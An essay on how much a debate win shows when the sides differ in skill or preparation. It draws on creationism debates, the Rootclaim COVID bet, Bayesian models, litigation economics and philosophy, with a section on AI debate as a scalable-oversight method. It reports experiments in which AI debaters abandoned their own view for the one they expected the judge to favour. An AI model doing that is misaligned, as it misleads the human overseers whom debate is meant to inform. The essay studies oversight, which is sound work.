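# What a debate win proves when one side is better prepared or more skilled

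## What a judged debate is, and how its two sides can be unequal

In a judged debate, two opposed sides argue and a third party names the winner. The third party may be a jury, a panel of adjudicators, an audience or, in recent research, an AI model. People often hold such debates to find out who is right, but a side can win because it is right, because it prepared more or because it argues better, and the result alone is not enough to tell which. This problem is old in politics and law. It has also been a technical problem since 2018, when AI researchers proposed that people supervise very capable AI systems by judging debates between two of them.

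A debate at Kutztown University in March 1994 illustrates the difficulty. Carlson Chambliss, an astronomer there, debated Duane Gish, a biochemist from the Institute for Creation Research, on whether evolution explains the scientific evidence better than creation does. Gish had debated more than 300 times. *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994) describes a polished slide show that he gave in much the same form at every stop. Its centrepiece was a challenge to explain how a butterfly could evolve, which Chambliss declined because butterflies were not his field. Chambliss's overhead projections were hard to read even from the front row, and he spent much of his opening hour attacking the physics of Gish's colleague Henry Morris. Gish replied that the debate was not about Morris's beliefs. Most of the crowd seems to have come from local churches. Trott's account is partisan, written to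 warn Gish's future opponents, but that makes its concession that Gish did well easier to believe.

Suppose a listener with no fixed view saw Gish do better than his opponent. Whether that listener should now believe creationism more depends on how much more likely Gish was to succeed if creationism is true than if it is false. Gish had 300 debates of experience, so he was likely to do well either way.

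### The parts of a debate

Every judged debate has a question, two sides, rules about time and turns, a judge and a verdict. In Kutztown some of these were vague, since the audience was the only judge and its laughter and applause were the only verdict. In a later debate on the origin of COVID-19, all of them were explicit. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that applies explicit probability calculations to disputed questions. He had a standing offer to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions, one of which was that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a little-known programmer, took the bet and argued that the virus had passed to people from animals at a market in Wuhan.

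Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, a blogger's account of the whole 15-hour debate, describes its terms. The two men agreed on two judges, one with a background in bacteriology and immunology and the other with experience in mathematical virology, and paid each $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work. In each of three sessions, both sides presented hour-and-a-half arguments and then took three hours of questions from the judges and each other. The judges decided in favor of Miller.

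The rules may favour one side, although they look like the most neutral of these parts. Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, complains that the usual format let a creationist speak for 45 minutes or an hour, making far more claims than anyone could answer in the time left. Scott, who then led the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, proposed a tighter format: ten minutes on a single topic, five for the reply, two to close, and then the same again with the roles reversed. Scott says Gish's institute rejected this format whenever it came up. This is an opponent's account, but it fits Gish's own advice. NCSE's *Winning the Creation Debate* (2004) summarises a set of training tapes in which Gish recommended a 60-minute opening, a 15-minute rebuttal and a 5-minute summary. Changing the timetable may shift the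 advantage from one debater to the other, even if the debaters and the question stay the same.

A judge can also give a verdict as a probability. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran written debates at New York University in which the judge gave a probability for each of two answers after every round and then chose whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped at once with 80% on the correct answer scored about −0.32, and one who stopped at once with 50% scored −1. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting their true confidence and stopping once another round would teach them too little to justify the penalty. An onlooker also learns more from a probability than from a bare win, since a judge at 51% and a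 judge at 99% would name the same winner.

### Performance, knowledge and truth

A verdict can measure which side performed better, which side knows more, or which position is true. In some contests, judges assess only performance. The University of Virginia's *The Jefferson Society crowns winners of the first Martin Skeptical Debate* reports that two students won $4,000 for making "the most convincing case" after arguing that AI will significantly increase biological risk within five years. Because the prize was for persuasiveness, their win is not a forecast of biological risk.

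NCSE made the same distinction after a debate that went well for its own side. When the science presenter Bill Nye debated the creationist Ken Ham in 2014, NCSE praised Nye's performance. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Bill Nye versus Ken Ham* quotes NCSE as saying that a debate shows who is the better orator, not necessarily who is right.

Wilf, who lost the COVID debate, distinguished between his opponent's knowledge, his skill and the evidence. He said in his closing argument that Miller had "much more knowledge" of the virus's origins and perhaps knew the subject better than anyone in the world. He also thought Miller so extraordinary a debater that skill could have drowned out the evidence. Wilf still did not change his mind, and by the end Rootclaim had published a revised analysis that gave a laboratory origin an even higher probability than before. Astral Codex Ten asks what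 is left of a case once its advocate has described the opponent that way. Wilf's answer was that Miller had won most of the small disputes but the judges had weighed the total wrongly. Someone can know more facts than his opponent and still add them up badly, but the person who knows more is more likely to be right, because somebody who has studied a question for longer has had more chances to find out that he was wrong. Miller had begun somewhere between neutral and favourable towards the laboratory theory, and changed sides as he read.

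Miller drew a similar distinction before the debate. He wrote that he was not very worried about being wrong on the science, but was afraid of choking on the day or not sleeping the night before. Either could have made him lose with the same knowledge and the same position, without changing where the virus came from.

### How the sides can differ

The easiest difference to see is that one side has rehearsed its case and its replies on the question and the other has not. In his tapes, Gish told would-be debaters to rehearse for timing, learn about the opponent's background and keep notes ready for the rebuttal. Presidential candidates also study film of their opponents and practise against stand-ins, according to an article from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV). In 2012, John Kerry played Mitt Romney in Barack Obama's practice debates. Heavy preparation is not a sign of a weak case.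 NCSE's *How Bill Nye Won the Debate* shows Nye at the organisation's office, preparing with its staff to defend the accepted science.

Debating skill is the ability to persuade judges whichever side one argues. Unlike rehearsed replies, which are useless on a new question, a practised speaker's timing, jokes and sense of what worries a judge still help. Michael and colleagues wanted this kind of skill when they recruited 12 undergraduates from their university's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience, to argue about short stories unrelated to any earlier tournament.

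The two sides can also differ in domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the subject in dispute. An expert's knowledge tends to be narrower than the question being debated. Chambliss was an expert, but the theory he was defending involves biology, geology and chemistry as well as astronomy, and an audience that hears "not my field" may well think the speaker has no answer. Gish spoke about all of these fields with what Trott calls only apparent competence.

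Two equally expert people may have unequal access to information. A company with its own internal records has an advantage over a plaintiff who has seen only the documents the company handed over, however good the plaintiff's lawyers are.

Finally, the two sides can differ in time and effort. Miller had spent far more hours on the COVID question than Wilf, and he had a ten-slide presentation ready for almost any challenge. Wilf later asked for future debates to be in writing, where quick recall matters less and each side can look things up before replying. For AI systems, the equivalent of hours is computation, the number of steps a system can run before it must answer.

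These differences need not all favour the same side. In Kutztown the astronomer, Chambliss, had the professional knowledge that bore on the age of the earth, and Gish had the practice at debating. Gish set the age of the earth aside by saying that the question was how things had formed, not when, which removed the topic closest to Chambliss's training. (This is also the advice on the tapes, which list the age of the earth among the subjects too technical for a debate.) Gish's practice therefore partly decided which expertise would count. In the COVID debate, by contrast, Miller had both the greater knowledge and the readier replies, though he had never debated before, so we can't tell from his win which of the two persuaded the judges.

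### Debate between AI systems

AI researchers took up judged debate because of a problem with supervision. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of their work, and those judgments are of little use once the work is too hard for humans to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. A supervisor who had to redo the project to grade it would gain nothing from the agent. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker supervisors check the work of more capable AI systems. This is hard because, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds, the methods have to stay reliable even when the supervisor cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

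Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to have two AI systems argue in front of a human. Both see a question and both state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One side's gain is the other's loss. (Some researchers also say "debate" when several AI models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps the two apart, since a vote has no judge.)

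In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge likes the sound of Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the one line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not a full comparison of the two places. A short debate might therefore settle a question whose full justification is far too long to read.

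The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth. They treat the claim as an empirical one that could be true in some settings and false in others. Later work has found a serious difficulty, which is that false arguments can be so long and tangled that the honest side cannot answer them briefly.

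Irving and colleagues also say that the two systems must be roughly matched in strength, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Their comparison with the board game Go helps explain why. An amateur who watches two professionals play one game can guess which of them is better without understanding the moves. A game can also help show whether a given position is a win for the player about to move, but it does this well only if both players are strong and about equally skilled. If a master beats a beginner from some position, the amateur learns something about the master's skill but almost nothing about the position.

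Researchers often express a debater's strength as an Elo rating, a score developed for chess and computed from past wins and losses. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one debater will beat the other. A debater with a 200-point lead should win about three debates in four, and one with a 400-point lead about ten in eleven. The rating measures success with judges, not how often the debater was right.

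The simplest way to match two AI debaters is to use one system for both sides, as Irving and colleagues suggest. The copies then have the same skill and training, but their jobs may not be equally easy, since one speaks first and one may be defending something false. In the original proposal, neither has to defend a false answer, because each picks its own and both may pick the same one. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, to ensure that one debater defends the wrong answer.

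The gap between the debaters and the judge is different, because oversight is of interest only where that gap is large, so experimenters have to create it. Michael and colleagues let their debaters read a story that the judge could not see, and allowed each debater 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid nothing from the judges, but used a stronger AI model to debate and weaker models or non-expert people to judge. The first method isolates a difference in information, while the second combines differences in knowledge, reasoning and persuasiveness, which is probably closer to how a real system would surpass its supervisors. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people may lie less in computation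 than in facts it has learned and they have not.

Debaters can still be unequal in how much computation they can do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the 2018 scheme assumed an honest debater could run a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. At size 50, a procedure that needs 2 to the power of 50 steps takes about a million billion, while one that needs 50 squared, a polynomial number, takes 2,500. They designed rules under which an honest debater can win using a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses an exponential number.

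To find out what the second debater contributes, researchers compare debate with a version that has only one, usually consultancy. In consultancy, a single AI or human expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In Michael and colleagues' version, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and had twice the space per turn so that the judge read as much in each round as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of how AI assistants are ordinarily trained, where people rate a system's answers and training pushes the system towards whatever they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the system learns to sound right. In consultancy, only the judge's questions can counter the consultant's skill and preparation.

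## How much a win should change a judge's belief

Even when a debater faces an opponent, a difference in their skill or preparation helps decide who wins. How far a judge should change her mind depends on how probable the result is if the claim is true, compared with how probable it is if the claim is false. Gish's listener had to make the same comparison. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' rule the judge should multiply her odds on the claim by it. A ratio of 1 leaves her belief unchanged, and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1.

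### A model of one debate

A small model shows how the ratio depends on the two debaters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding. Debater A defends a claim and debater B attacks it. A's lead in preparation and ability together is g, the skill gap, and t is the truth advantage, which goes to whichever of them is right. Both are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, so 0 means an even chance, 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1 and 3 means odds of 20 to 1. The function s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. A wins with probability s(g + t) if the claim is true and s(g − t) if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a win by A is therefore

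s(g + t) / s(g − t)

and, because 1 − s(x) = s(−x), the likelihood ratio of a loss by A is

s(−g − t) / s(−g + t).

The table gives the results for t = 1 and a judge who starts at 50%.

| A's lead (g) | A wins if the claim is true | A wins if it is false | Ratio after a win | Belief after a win | Ratio after a loss | Belief after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equals) | 73% | 27% | 2.72 | 73% | 0.37 | 27% |
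| 3 (A is the favourite) | 98% | 88% | 1.11 | 53% | 0.15 | 13% |
| −3 (A is the underdog) | 12% | 2% | 6.6 | 87% | 0.90 | 47% |

A lead of 3 in log-odds is large but not absurd. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard Elo formula, in which a debater with a lead of D points wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so a lead of 3 is about 520.

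The favourite wins almost as often when she is wrong as when she is right, so a win raises the judge's belief that she is right only from 50% to 53%. If she loses, it falls to 13%, because her losses, though rare either way, are much rarer when she is right. She wins about 93% of the time, so only about 7% of debates change the judge's belief by much.

A judge who wrongly assumes that the debaters are equally matched will give the winner's claim a 73% chance of being true, whoever wins. She should give it only 53% if the favourite won and 87% if the underdog did. If the favourite defends the truth in half of the debates, a judge who always sides with the winner will be right 55% of the time, compared with 73% when the debaters are equal.

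Often the judge simply doesn't know the gap. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that A is B's equal and that A leads by 3. She should average the chances of winning, not the ratios. A then wins 86% of the time if the claim is true and 57% of the time if it is false, which gives a ratio of 1.5 and a belief of 60%. The win also raises the probability that A was the favourite all along from 50% to 65%. (The philosopher Alvin Goldman has studied a related inference, from performance to expertise.)

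However unevenly matched the two sides are, a single debate cannot multiply or divide the judge's odds by more than e^(2t), which is 7.4 when t is 1. The judge's new belief also depends on the starting belief. A judge who gives the claim a 10% chance should raise that to 23% if the side arguing for it beats an equal opponent, but only to 11% if that side was the favourite.

### Where the truth advantage comes from

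Being right helps a debater because it usually gives them more to say. Heckett and Conitzer (2025) make this idea precise in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity, and asks two opposed economists for examples. Of 40 relevant increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician does not know which has the 32. Both can easily produce four genuine examples, so seeing four from each does not help the politician decide who is right.

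In one of their solutions, the politician announces a random ranking of all the possible answers in advance, and whoever gives the higher-ranked answer wins. This works because the economist with more answers to choose from is more likely to have a highly ranked one. If each economist must name one example, the better-supported side wins 80% of the time (32 in 40). If each must name a set of four, the better-supported side can choose among 35,960 sets and its rival among only 70, so the better-supported side wins 99.8% of the time.

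This works only if both economists know their own examples. If the one with 32 examples has prepared badly and can recall only 8, the contest is even and the politician learns nothing. A debater defending the true answer still has to prepare to find the arguments that support it.

Experimenters can measure t when they know the answers. Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. They gave each model one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones, and the models did better with the correct answers. When a model debates a copy of itself, g is zero, and t is the difference between its two ratings divided by 174. The judge's accuracy is then s(t). AI judges reached 76% with the strongest debaters, which would put t at about 1.15, close to the value in the table. Human judges reached 88%,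 which would put t at about 2, but people got 60% right without a debate, so part of that value comes from the judges' own guesses.

### Holding the debate twice

If the judge does not know how large the gap in skill or preparation is, she can have the same two debaters swap sides and argue the question again.

Suppose A wins both debates. Whether the claim is true or false, A was right in one debate and wrong in the other, so the probability of two wins is s(g + t) × s(g − t) in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the judge's belief in the claim should not change, although the judge has learned a good deal about A.

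Suppose the claim wins both times, once with A defending it and once with B. The probability of two wins is s(g + t) × s(−g + t) if the claim is true and s(g − t) × s(−g − t) if it is false. Because s(x)/s(−x) = e^x, the ratio of the first probability to the second is e^(g + t) × e^(−g + t) = e^(2t), so the gap g cancels. With t = 1, the ratio is 7.4 and the judge's belief rises from 50% to 88%, whether the debaters are equals or a master and a beginner.

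A drawback of swapping sides is that a strong favourite usually wins both debates. With g = 3, one debater wins both in about 87% of pairs, and the judge learns nothing about the claim from those pairs. When the debaters are equally matched, the figure is 39%. At g = 3, a judge would need seven or eight pairs, on average, to get one that bears on the claim. Even that assumes the pairs are independent, and in practice the debaters would repeat themselves.

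Researchers use the same procedure for the opposite purpose, to measure debaters. Khan and colleagues, and later Reedi, Gaven and colleagues in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), swap the debaters' assigned answers and average each debater's wins over both assignments, because some answers are easier to defend than others. For this purpose, the informative pairs of debates are those in which the same debater wins both times.

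### Where the model fails

The model treats g and t as separate, but they probably are not. A false argument loses because somebody points out what is wrong with it, and a weak enough opponent may never find the flaw, so t shrinks as g grows. If t falls from 1 to 0.2 when the lead is 3, the favourite's win is almost no evidence for her claim (a ratio of 1.02), and her defeat is much weaker evidence against it. Her defeat now lowers the judge's belief from 50% to 41%, rather than to 13%, because a bad night explains the loss nearly as well as a false claim does. A swapped pair won by one position raises the judge's belief only to 60%, because swapping removes the favourite's lead from the calculation but doesn't supply the objections that the weaker debater never thought of.

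Some evidence supports this. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was weak argument from the debater who was right, usually a poor choice of quotations. They also found that t grew as debaters became more persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a similar study over a wider range of tasks, found that the correct side had an advantage with every debater but that this advantage did not clearly grow with skill, so the pattern may be particular to questions about hidden texts. Carro and colleagues, in their 2026 study of human and AI judges, point to null results for debate on code and logic tasks in which the critic had no advantage over the judge and so had little to add.

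Some positions are also easier to argue than others, whether or not they are true. We can model this by adding a term b to the log-odds that the claim's defender wins. Suppose b is 2, the debaters are equally skilled, and t is still 1. If the claim wins both halves of a swapped pair, the ratio falls from 7.4 to 1.7, and the right belief falls from 88% to 63%. Swapping sides doesn't cancel b, because b belongs to the position rather than to either debater. If one debater wins both halves, the claim has won once and lost once. That result was neutral without b, but it should now lower the judge's belief to 19%, because the claim lost a debate despite being easier to argue.

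Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found what looks like a large effect of this kind. They ran repeated debates on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with different AI models arguing each side. On a given question, the AI judge chose the same position about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it. The researchers suspect the judge was largely following its own prior beliefs. The position plainly mattered more than which model argued for it, but because these questions have no agreed answers, nobody can say how much of the 85% was bias and how much was good judgment.

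Speaking order can behave like either g or b. In the same experiments, when the debaters took turns, the judge strongly favoured whoever spoke second in all but one of the pairings. This advantage cancels across a swapped pair if A speaks second in both halves, but not if the side attacking the claim always speaks second, because the advantage then belongs to the position rather than the debater. The 2024 study of weaker judges found no significant difference between turn-taking and simultaneous arguments, so the effect evidently varies with the judge and the task.

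Finally, debaters choose their opponents and their topics. Suppose an advocate is on average an even match for the people who might oppose him, but accepts only those he leads by 3. A judge who reasons from the average will again reach 73% when she should reach 53%, and a long record makes the mistake worse. If she treats ten of his wins as wins between equals, she multiplies her odds by about 22,000. The correct figure is about 3, and even this is too high if the advocate gave the same talk ten times and each opponent missed the same flaw. For this reason, Gish's 300 debates are weaker evidence than they seem.

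Lawsuits have the same problem, since most disputes never reach a courtroom. *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (Gelbach, 2013) separates the chance that a plaintiff wins a trial, given both parties' beliefs, from the rule that determines which beliefs lead to a trial. The share of trials that plaintiffs win depends on both, so we can't infer the merits of all disputes, or the quality of the courts, from that share alone.

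### Whether the debater chose the side

So far we have assumed that the side A argues carries no information. This is correct if a coin flip assigned the sides, because the flip doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. If A examined the question and then chose a side, the choice is evidence even before the debate starts. If A picks the right side with probability q, the choice has a likelihood ratio of q/(1 − q) in favor of that side.

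The 2024 study of weaker judges gives an idea of how much a judge could learn from knowing which side the debating model would have chosen. The experimenters asked the model for its own answer, then found the side that matched it in debates they had already run with assigned sides. The matching side was correct in 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of questions where everyone had the same information and 71% of questions involving images. These figures correspond to likelihood ratios of 7.3, 5.3 and 2.4. For the text questions, knowing the model's choice is slightly stronger evidence than the most surprising upset in the table, the underdog's win, which has a ratio of 6.6.

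Multiplying the ratio for the choice by the ratio for the win would be wrong, though, because it treats them as independent. The questions on which a model chooses the wrong side are probably harder than average, and judges are more likely to get them wrong too. In the same study, judges were much worse at noticing a wrong choice when the model argued alone than when an opponent answered it. An opponent is therefore still necessary when the model chooses its side.

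A debater's choice of side is evidence only if the truth could have influenced it. Miller changed sides as he read about the origin of COVID-19, so the side he ended on was some evidence about the question. Gish would have defended creation at Kutztown whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio for his choice is close to 1. The same applies to a lawyer who takes any client.

A debater who wants to win may instead choose whatever the judge already believes. In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models that were told before choosing a side that the judge would likely disagree with them often abandoned their own position for the one they expected the judge to like. They rarely did so without a description of the judge. A side chosen this way is evidence of what the judge believes, not of which answer is correct. When sides were assigned, the same models were more persuasive if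 they were defending what they believed, so a debater's performance can reveal its beliefs even when it had no choice of side. This helps a judge only as far as those beliefs are true, since a debater would have the same advantage when defending a false belief it sincerely held.

### Effort and truth in lawsuits

Economists have built models of trials on the same two ingredients. The best known is by Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, who made success in a lawsuit depend on the defendant's true degree of fault and on the efforts of both sides. As Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, state the formula, the plaintiff wins with probability

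p = F·x^α / (F·x^α + (1 − F)·y^α)

where x is the plaintiff's effort, y is the defendant's, F is the degree of fault between 0 and 1, and α is how decisive effort is. In log-odds the two ingredients simply add:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α·ln(x/y) + ln(F/(1 − F)).

The effort term is g. The fault term corresponds to t, and is +1 when F is 0.73 and −1 when F is 0.27. To get a lead of 3, a plaintiff needs to spend 20 times as much as the defendant if α is 1, and 400 times as much if α is one half.

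Hirshleifer and Osborne consider an outcome just when the plaintiff's success equals the defendant's degree of fault. In the formula, this happens when both sides put in equal effort. If the defendant is 30% at fault and the plaintiff puts in twice as much effort as the defendant, the plaintiff's chance of winning rises from 30% to 46% when α is 1, and to 38% when α is one half.

Each side chooses its effort by deciding how much to spend. Suppose each pays its own costs and spends until another dollar would add no more than a dollar to its expected winnings. With equal stakes, the formula implies that both sides spend the same, however strong or weak the case, and p equals F. With unequal stakes, the side with more at stake spends more. A company that expects one defeat to bring 20 similar claims may have 20 times as much to lose as the person suing it, and will prepare more whether or not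 it is at fault.

In an earlier model from Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (1988), the judge counts the plaintiff's arguments, adds the merits of the case, and finds for the plaintiff if the total exceeds the defendant's arguments plus a random disturbance. If the disturbance follows a logistic distribution and research has diminishing returns, merits and effort again add in log-odds. An extra argument counts most when the case is close. Katz shows that the underdog therefore spends less when the favourite spends more, while the favourite spends more when the underdog does. A large gap in preparation may arise partly because one side saw that it was going to lose.

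*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) models a judge who uses Bayes' rule to weigh the evidence each side produces but ignores how much each side spent to find it. Her verdict then depends on the truth, her own bias and the two sides' resources, and Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that the bigger spender can mislead her. She makes the same error as a judge who assumes that g is zero.

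How she turns belief into a verdict also matters. Suppose she finds for the plaintiff whenever her belief exceeds 50%, has no initial bias, and chance plays no part. Suppose also that evidence grows in proportion to spending, and that equal spending produces 2.7 times as much evidence for the side that is right. The right side then always wins, provided neither side outspends the other by more than 2.7 to 1. Beyond that ratio, the bigger spender always wins, so the verdict contains no information about the facts. In the logistic model, a favourite's win loses its value as evidence gradually rather than at a threshold.

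Osório and Luppi doubt that money can go so far. They give each side's arguments a fixed strength, a for the plaintiff and b for the defendant, each above one half and at most 1. The weak part of a side's case helps its opponent. If the plaintiff puts in effort x and the defendant y, with constant returns to effort, the plaintiff wins with probability (a·x + (1 − b)·y)/(x + y), which can never exceed a. Suppose that a is 0.9 and b is 0.6 when the plaintiff is right, and the other way round when he is wrong. A plaintiff with unlimited resources then wins 90% of the time when right and 60% when wrong. His win is 1.5 times as likely if he is right, so a judge who began at 50% should go to 60%. With equal spending she should go to 65%, so in this model the imbalance lowers her final belief by only five percentage points. How much a favourite's win should change a judge's belief depends heavily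 on whether real arguments have such a ceiling, and the formula alone cannot settle that.

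## What a listener can infer from how well someone argues

A judge rarely knows how much more skilled one debater is than the other, or how much being right helps a debater win. She can only observe who answered whom, how readily, and how well each speaker seemed to know the subject. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much she can infer from this, and about what she should do if the side she agrees with loses.

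### The orator and the doctor

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it. He says he used to go with his brother, a doctor, to visit patients who refused medicine or surgery, and he persuaded them when his brother could not. He was using his skill to support a doctor's knowledge, but the patients were no better able to judge the treatment than before.

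Socrates asks which audiences the boast applies to. In the Perseus text, Gorgias agrees that it applies to a crowd of people ignorant of medicine, and that the orator would not be more persuasive than the doctor before people who know the subject. The orator therefore doesn't need to know about health, only to seem knowledgeable to people who don't. The skill gap between two debaters thus depends partly on the judge, and an orator with a large advantage before the assembly might have none before a panel of doctors.

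Aristotle argues in *Rhetoric* that true and just things naturally tend to prevail, because the facts do not support both sides equally well. What is true is "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in." If judges still decide wrongly, he blames the speakers who should have won. This is one reason he teaches rhetoric to honest people. He wants them to be able to argue both sides of a question so that they see the facts clearly and can answer an opponent who argues unfairly.

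The two views are compatible, since being right can help a debater even when skill helps more. Aristotle himself accepts that some audiences can't be instructed, however exact the speaker's knowledge. He also thinks jurors are easier to sway than citizens in an assembly, because jurors decide other people's affairs rather than their own. But his rule about blame is little help to a listener who sees one side argue badly and lose, because she doesn't know whether she heard a poor defence of a true claim or the best available defence of a false one.

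### Two experts and a novice

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a listener can make a justified choice between two rival experts without becoming an expert herself. He assumes she has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to use in choosing. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about the subject and can apply them to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows all the evidence and all the published opinions but may be wrong on the main questions. Such an expert could still answer objections fluently.

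*Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) adapts a US Supreme Court case that shows how hard it is for a novice to judge experts' arguments. An electrician who smokes has lung cancer and blames PCBs, chemicals in the transformers he worked on. Two professors of medicine support him, citing studies of mice and a fresh analysis of data on people. A juror can find out whether the man smoked. Goldman calls claims that a novice can check exoteric. The claim that the mouse studies were sound is esoteric, because only someone with the relevant expertise can check it. Even a juror who accepts every study can't easily judge how far results in mice support a conclusion about people.

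A statement that only experts can judge can later become one that anyone can check. Only experts can now say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know.

Goldman then distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener's belief. In direct argumentative justification, she accepts the conclusion because she has good reason to accept the premises and to think they support it. Novices can seldom do this because so many of the premises are esoteric. In indirect argumentative justification, she infers from the way the experts argued that the better performance probably came from greater expertise, and then that the person with greater expertise is probably right. She doesn't need to share the expert's reasons, as long as she has grounds for thinking the expert has good ones.

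Goldman calls it dialectical superiority when one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence from the other, who never rebuts anything in return. A novice can't tell whether any of the rebuttals is sound, but Goldman thinks the pattern is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first expert has more information or uses it better. He trusts quick and smooth replies much less, because they can come from debating skill or witness coaching as well as from long familiarity with the subject.

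His warning should also apply to dialectical superiority itself, because the novice is counting apparent rebuttals, which a debater can prepare in advance. At Kutztown, Gish, who had 300 debates behind him, had replies to Chambliss's main points, while Chambliss had no reply to the butterfly challenge. That is close to the pattern that is supposed to indicate expertise.

A careful novice can do a little better than count replies. Novices can often tell whether a reply addresses an objection even when they can't judge whether the reply is true. When Gish set aside the age of the earth, for example, a listener needed no astronomy to notice that he had not answered the evidence about it.

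The evidence also weakens at each step of the indirect route, from arguing better to knowing more to being right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better-informed of two experts shows dialectical superiority in 60% of debates, the worse-informed one does so in 20%, and neither does in the rest. Suppose also that the better-informed expert is right 80% of the time. A novice with no initial preference who sees expert A dominate should think it 75% likely that A knows more, but only 65% likely that A is right. If coaching the worse-informed experts changes the first two figures to 45% and 35%, she should think it 56% likely that A knows more and 54% likely that A is right after seeing the same performance.

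Goldman lists four other sources of evidence: whether other experts agree, the ratings qualified people give the two rivals (including through credentials), what interests or biases each rival has, and how often each has been right before. He thinks the last may be the best, though a juror rarely has access to it. A record of being right differs from a record of winning debates. Anyone can check an astronomer's eclipse predictions when the day arrives. Gish's 300 debates show how audiences responded to him, but no later event settled whether he was right.

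### When a convincing manner is for sale

The legal scholar Scott Brewer is more pessimistic. Goldman credits him with the point that demeanour, the manner in which a witness speaks, is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Such a market thrived in ancient Greece, where the sophists taught rhetoric, and it thrives now in legal systems where each side hires its own experts. A confident manner might ordinarily reflect knowledge, at least a little. But when lawyers will pay for that manner, both sides have a reason to hire experts who have it, and a listener can infer more from it about each side's budget than about the facts.

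In the rest of the argument, as Dillon describes it, Brewer considers four ways a juror could choose between expert witnesses. She can judge the science herself, but she lacks the training. She can look for general failures of reasoning, such as self-contradiction, but few are plain enough for a layperson to spot. She can go by demeanour, but it has no particular connection with the strength of the evidence. Or she can compare credentials, but she has to know which ones matter, and opposing experts often have equally good ones. Brewer concludes that a non-expert choosing between sincere experts with similar credentials will do no better, on average, than by tossing a coin.

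That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Brewer shows that each sign is unreliable, but several unreliable signs can still be informative together. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did much better with a debate than without one. But the debaters could quote from the hidden story, which gave the judge evidence that a non-expert could assess. Two toxicologists who disagree about mouse studies may have no comparable evidence to offer a jury.

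Brewer also objects for a reason that does not depend on accuracy. A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdict. He wants the person with the legal authority to decide to also understand the basic tools of scientific analysis. This takes up the point Gorgias conceded to Socrates, that an orator has no advantage over a doctor before people who know medicine.

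### Losing an argument oneself

A listener may already believe what the winner argued against. In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus complains on behalf of such listeners. They feel that Socrates leads them slightly astray at each step because they lack practice at question and answer. The small errors add up, and they end like weak draughts players with no move left, though "all the time they are in the right." For instance, they can't fault his argument that philosophers should rule, but they can see that real philosophers turn out strange or useless. Socrates agrees with them about the philosophers but still maintains that philosophers should rule.

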